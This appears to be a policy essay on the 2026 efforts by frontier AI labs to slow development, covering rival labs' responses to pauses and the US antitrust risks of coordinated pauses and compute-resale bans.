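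Rivals responded faster to a proposal in September than any had responded to a pause. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of Amodei's 12 September call for a slower pace within hours. Altman also matched Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators, the clearest case in 2026 of one lab copying another's voluntary step, though evaluators cost much less than a halt in training.

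Zuckerberg did not endorse the call to slow down. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that labs already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, since consumers will never buy a dangerous product. He distinguished refusing to build better cars from refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. That fits Meta's decision to delay the launch of a Muse model.

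Rivals didn't wait for OpenAI during its 11-day halt in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day, 22 September, according to Tech Trenches. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around 1 October, as the halt was ending. Both companies must have finished training these models before the halt began, so the releases are weak evidence of whether either would have joined a longer one.

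Google released models even faster in the autumn. On 18 November, about three weeks after Anthropic disclosed its delayed pretraining run, Google announced another model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, and Google said it ranked third overall on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Nobody outside Google knows whether it changed its pretraining plans, because a change would show up in releases only months later.

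On 30 November, within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's response, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want flexible limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become. UA.News explains that a developer would have to show it had protected itself against the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people could monitor what a model was doing.

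OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledged that labs calculate it differently, which would make their results difficult to compare. Altman and Brockman also want the industry to agree on shared safety standards, so that a careful company doesn't lose out to careless ones. The payoff table shows this problem, and standards would solve it only if labs couldn't get away with ignoring them. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The outlet's comparison of the two proposals mentions no delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's six weeks.

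Rivals quickly agreed that the industry should slow down, but none is known to have stopped training because another lab did. This doesn't settle what would happen after a larger pause. Anthropic's delay was short, the company disclosed it late, and it didn't ask anyone to join. The pause that supporters imagined in June would have differed on all three points.

### Why a pause decided alone is legally safer

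A lab that hopes its rivals will also pause has to be careful about how it asks them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors (the "rule of reason"). But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever the justification (illegal "per se"). Section 1 covers only agreements, so it doesn't apply to a lab that pauses alone.

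The legal risk grows as a joint pause becomes more effective. Felstead sees little concern if each lab decides for itself under public pressure. Separate contracts with a shared auditor who can trigger a halt are easier to defend than a direct pact, but still work somewhat like one. A formal agreement among the labs is the riskiest. The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would help a pause hold would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

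Safety may not be much of a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their evidence is the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The alleged harm is to paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement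 on AI*).

American courts generally require more than similar behaviour to find an agreement, since competitors can react to the same events independently. But a public promise to pause if others do could look like an offer, and a rival's pause could then look like acceptance. A lab that wants to avoid this would announce its pause as its own decision, made for its own reasons, though it could still hope that others follow. This limits the signalling strategy, because a plaintiff would quote a direct request for rivals to join, as the June proposal imagined.

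Competition lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the labs had made their position harder to defend by talking about going slower, when they could have talked about developing safety rules together, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises companies that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover such agreements.

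The government has been unwilling to grant an antitrust exemption. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was friendlier, saying any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. The agencies' 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks is a possible model, but it covers technical warnings, not the pace of development. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

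### A shared ban on reselling compute

Several labs could prevent most of the leakage by promising each other not to resell compute during a pause. No court or regulator seems to have considered such an agreement, so its legality has to be judged from the general rules. It would probably bring back the antitrust risk, even if each lab decided for itself when to pause.

A ban on leasing idle chips to rivals could raise antitrust problems because it would itself be an agreement between competitors. If Google, Meta and SpaceX agreed not to lease idle chips to any other frontier developer, they would be jointly withholding a scarce product, and a smaller developer could claim that they were keeping it out of the market. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to rent each other's freed clusters, that would be an agreement between buyers, which can also be illegal. Defenders could argue that the ban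 supported a legitimate safety project, but that would be harder to show if the labs had also agreed to slow down together. Mondaq advises companies to check whether a safety collaboration would exclude others, which a resale ban is meant to do.

A single lab's promise about its own chips is legally much safer than an agreement between labs. American companies are mostly free to choose their customers, unless they have enough market power that a refusal helps them to monopolise a market. So a lab that owns its chips could announce, without making an agreement with anyone, that it would leave them idle or lease them only to companies that don't train frontier models.

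A lab that rents its compute may need its provider's cooperation to make the same promise. A clause stopping the provider from reselling the machines to the lab's rivals would be an agreement under antitrust law, though courts usually judge terms between a supplier and its customer by weighing benefits and harms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as supplying it with compute, so a court might be more sceptical of such a clause. A lab that kept paying for the machines and declined to sublease them would avoid this problem, but only until its lease ran out.

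A law could remove most of the risk for both. Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Congress could include a rule on what happens to the compute, but he sees no sign that such a law is coming.
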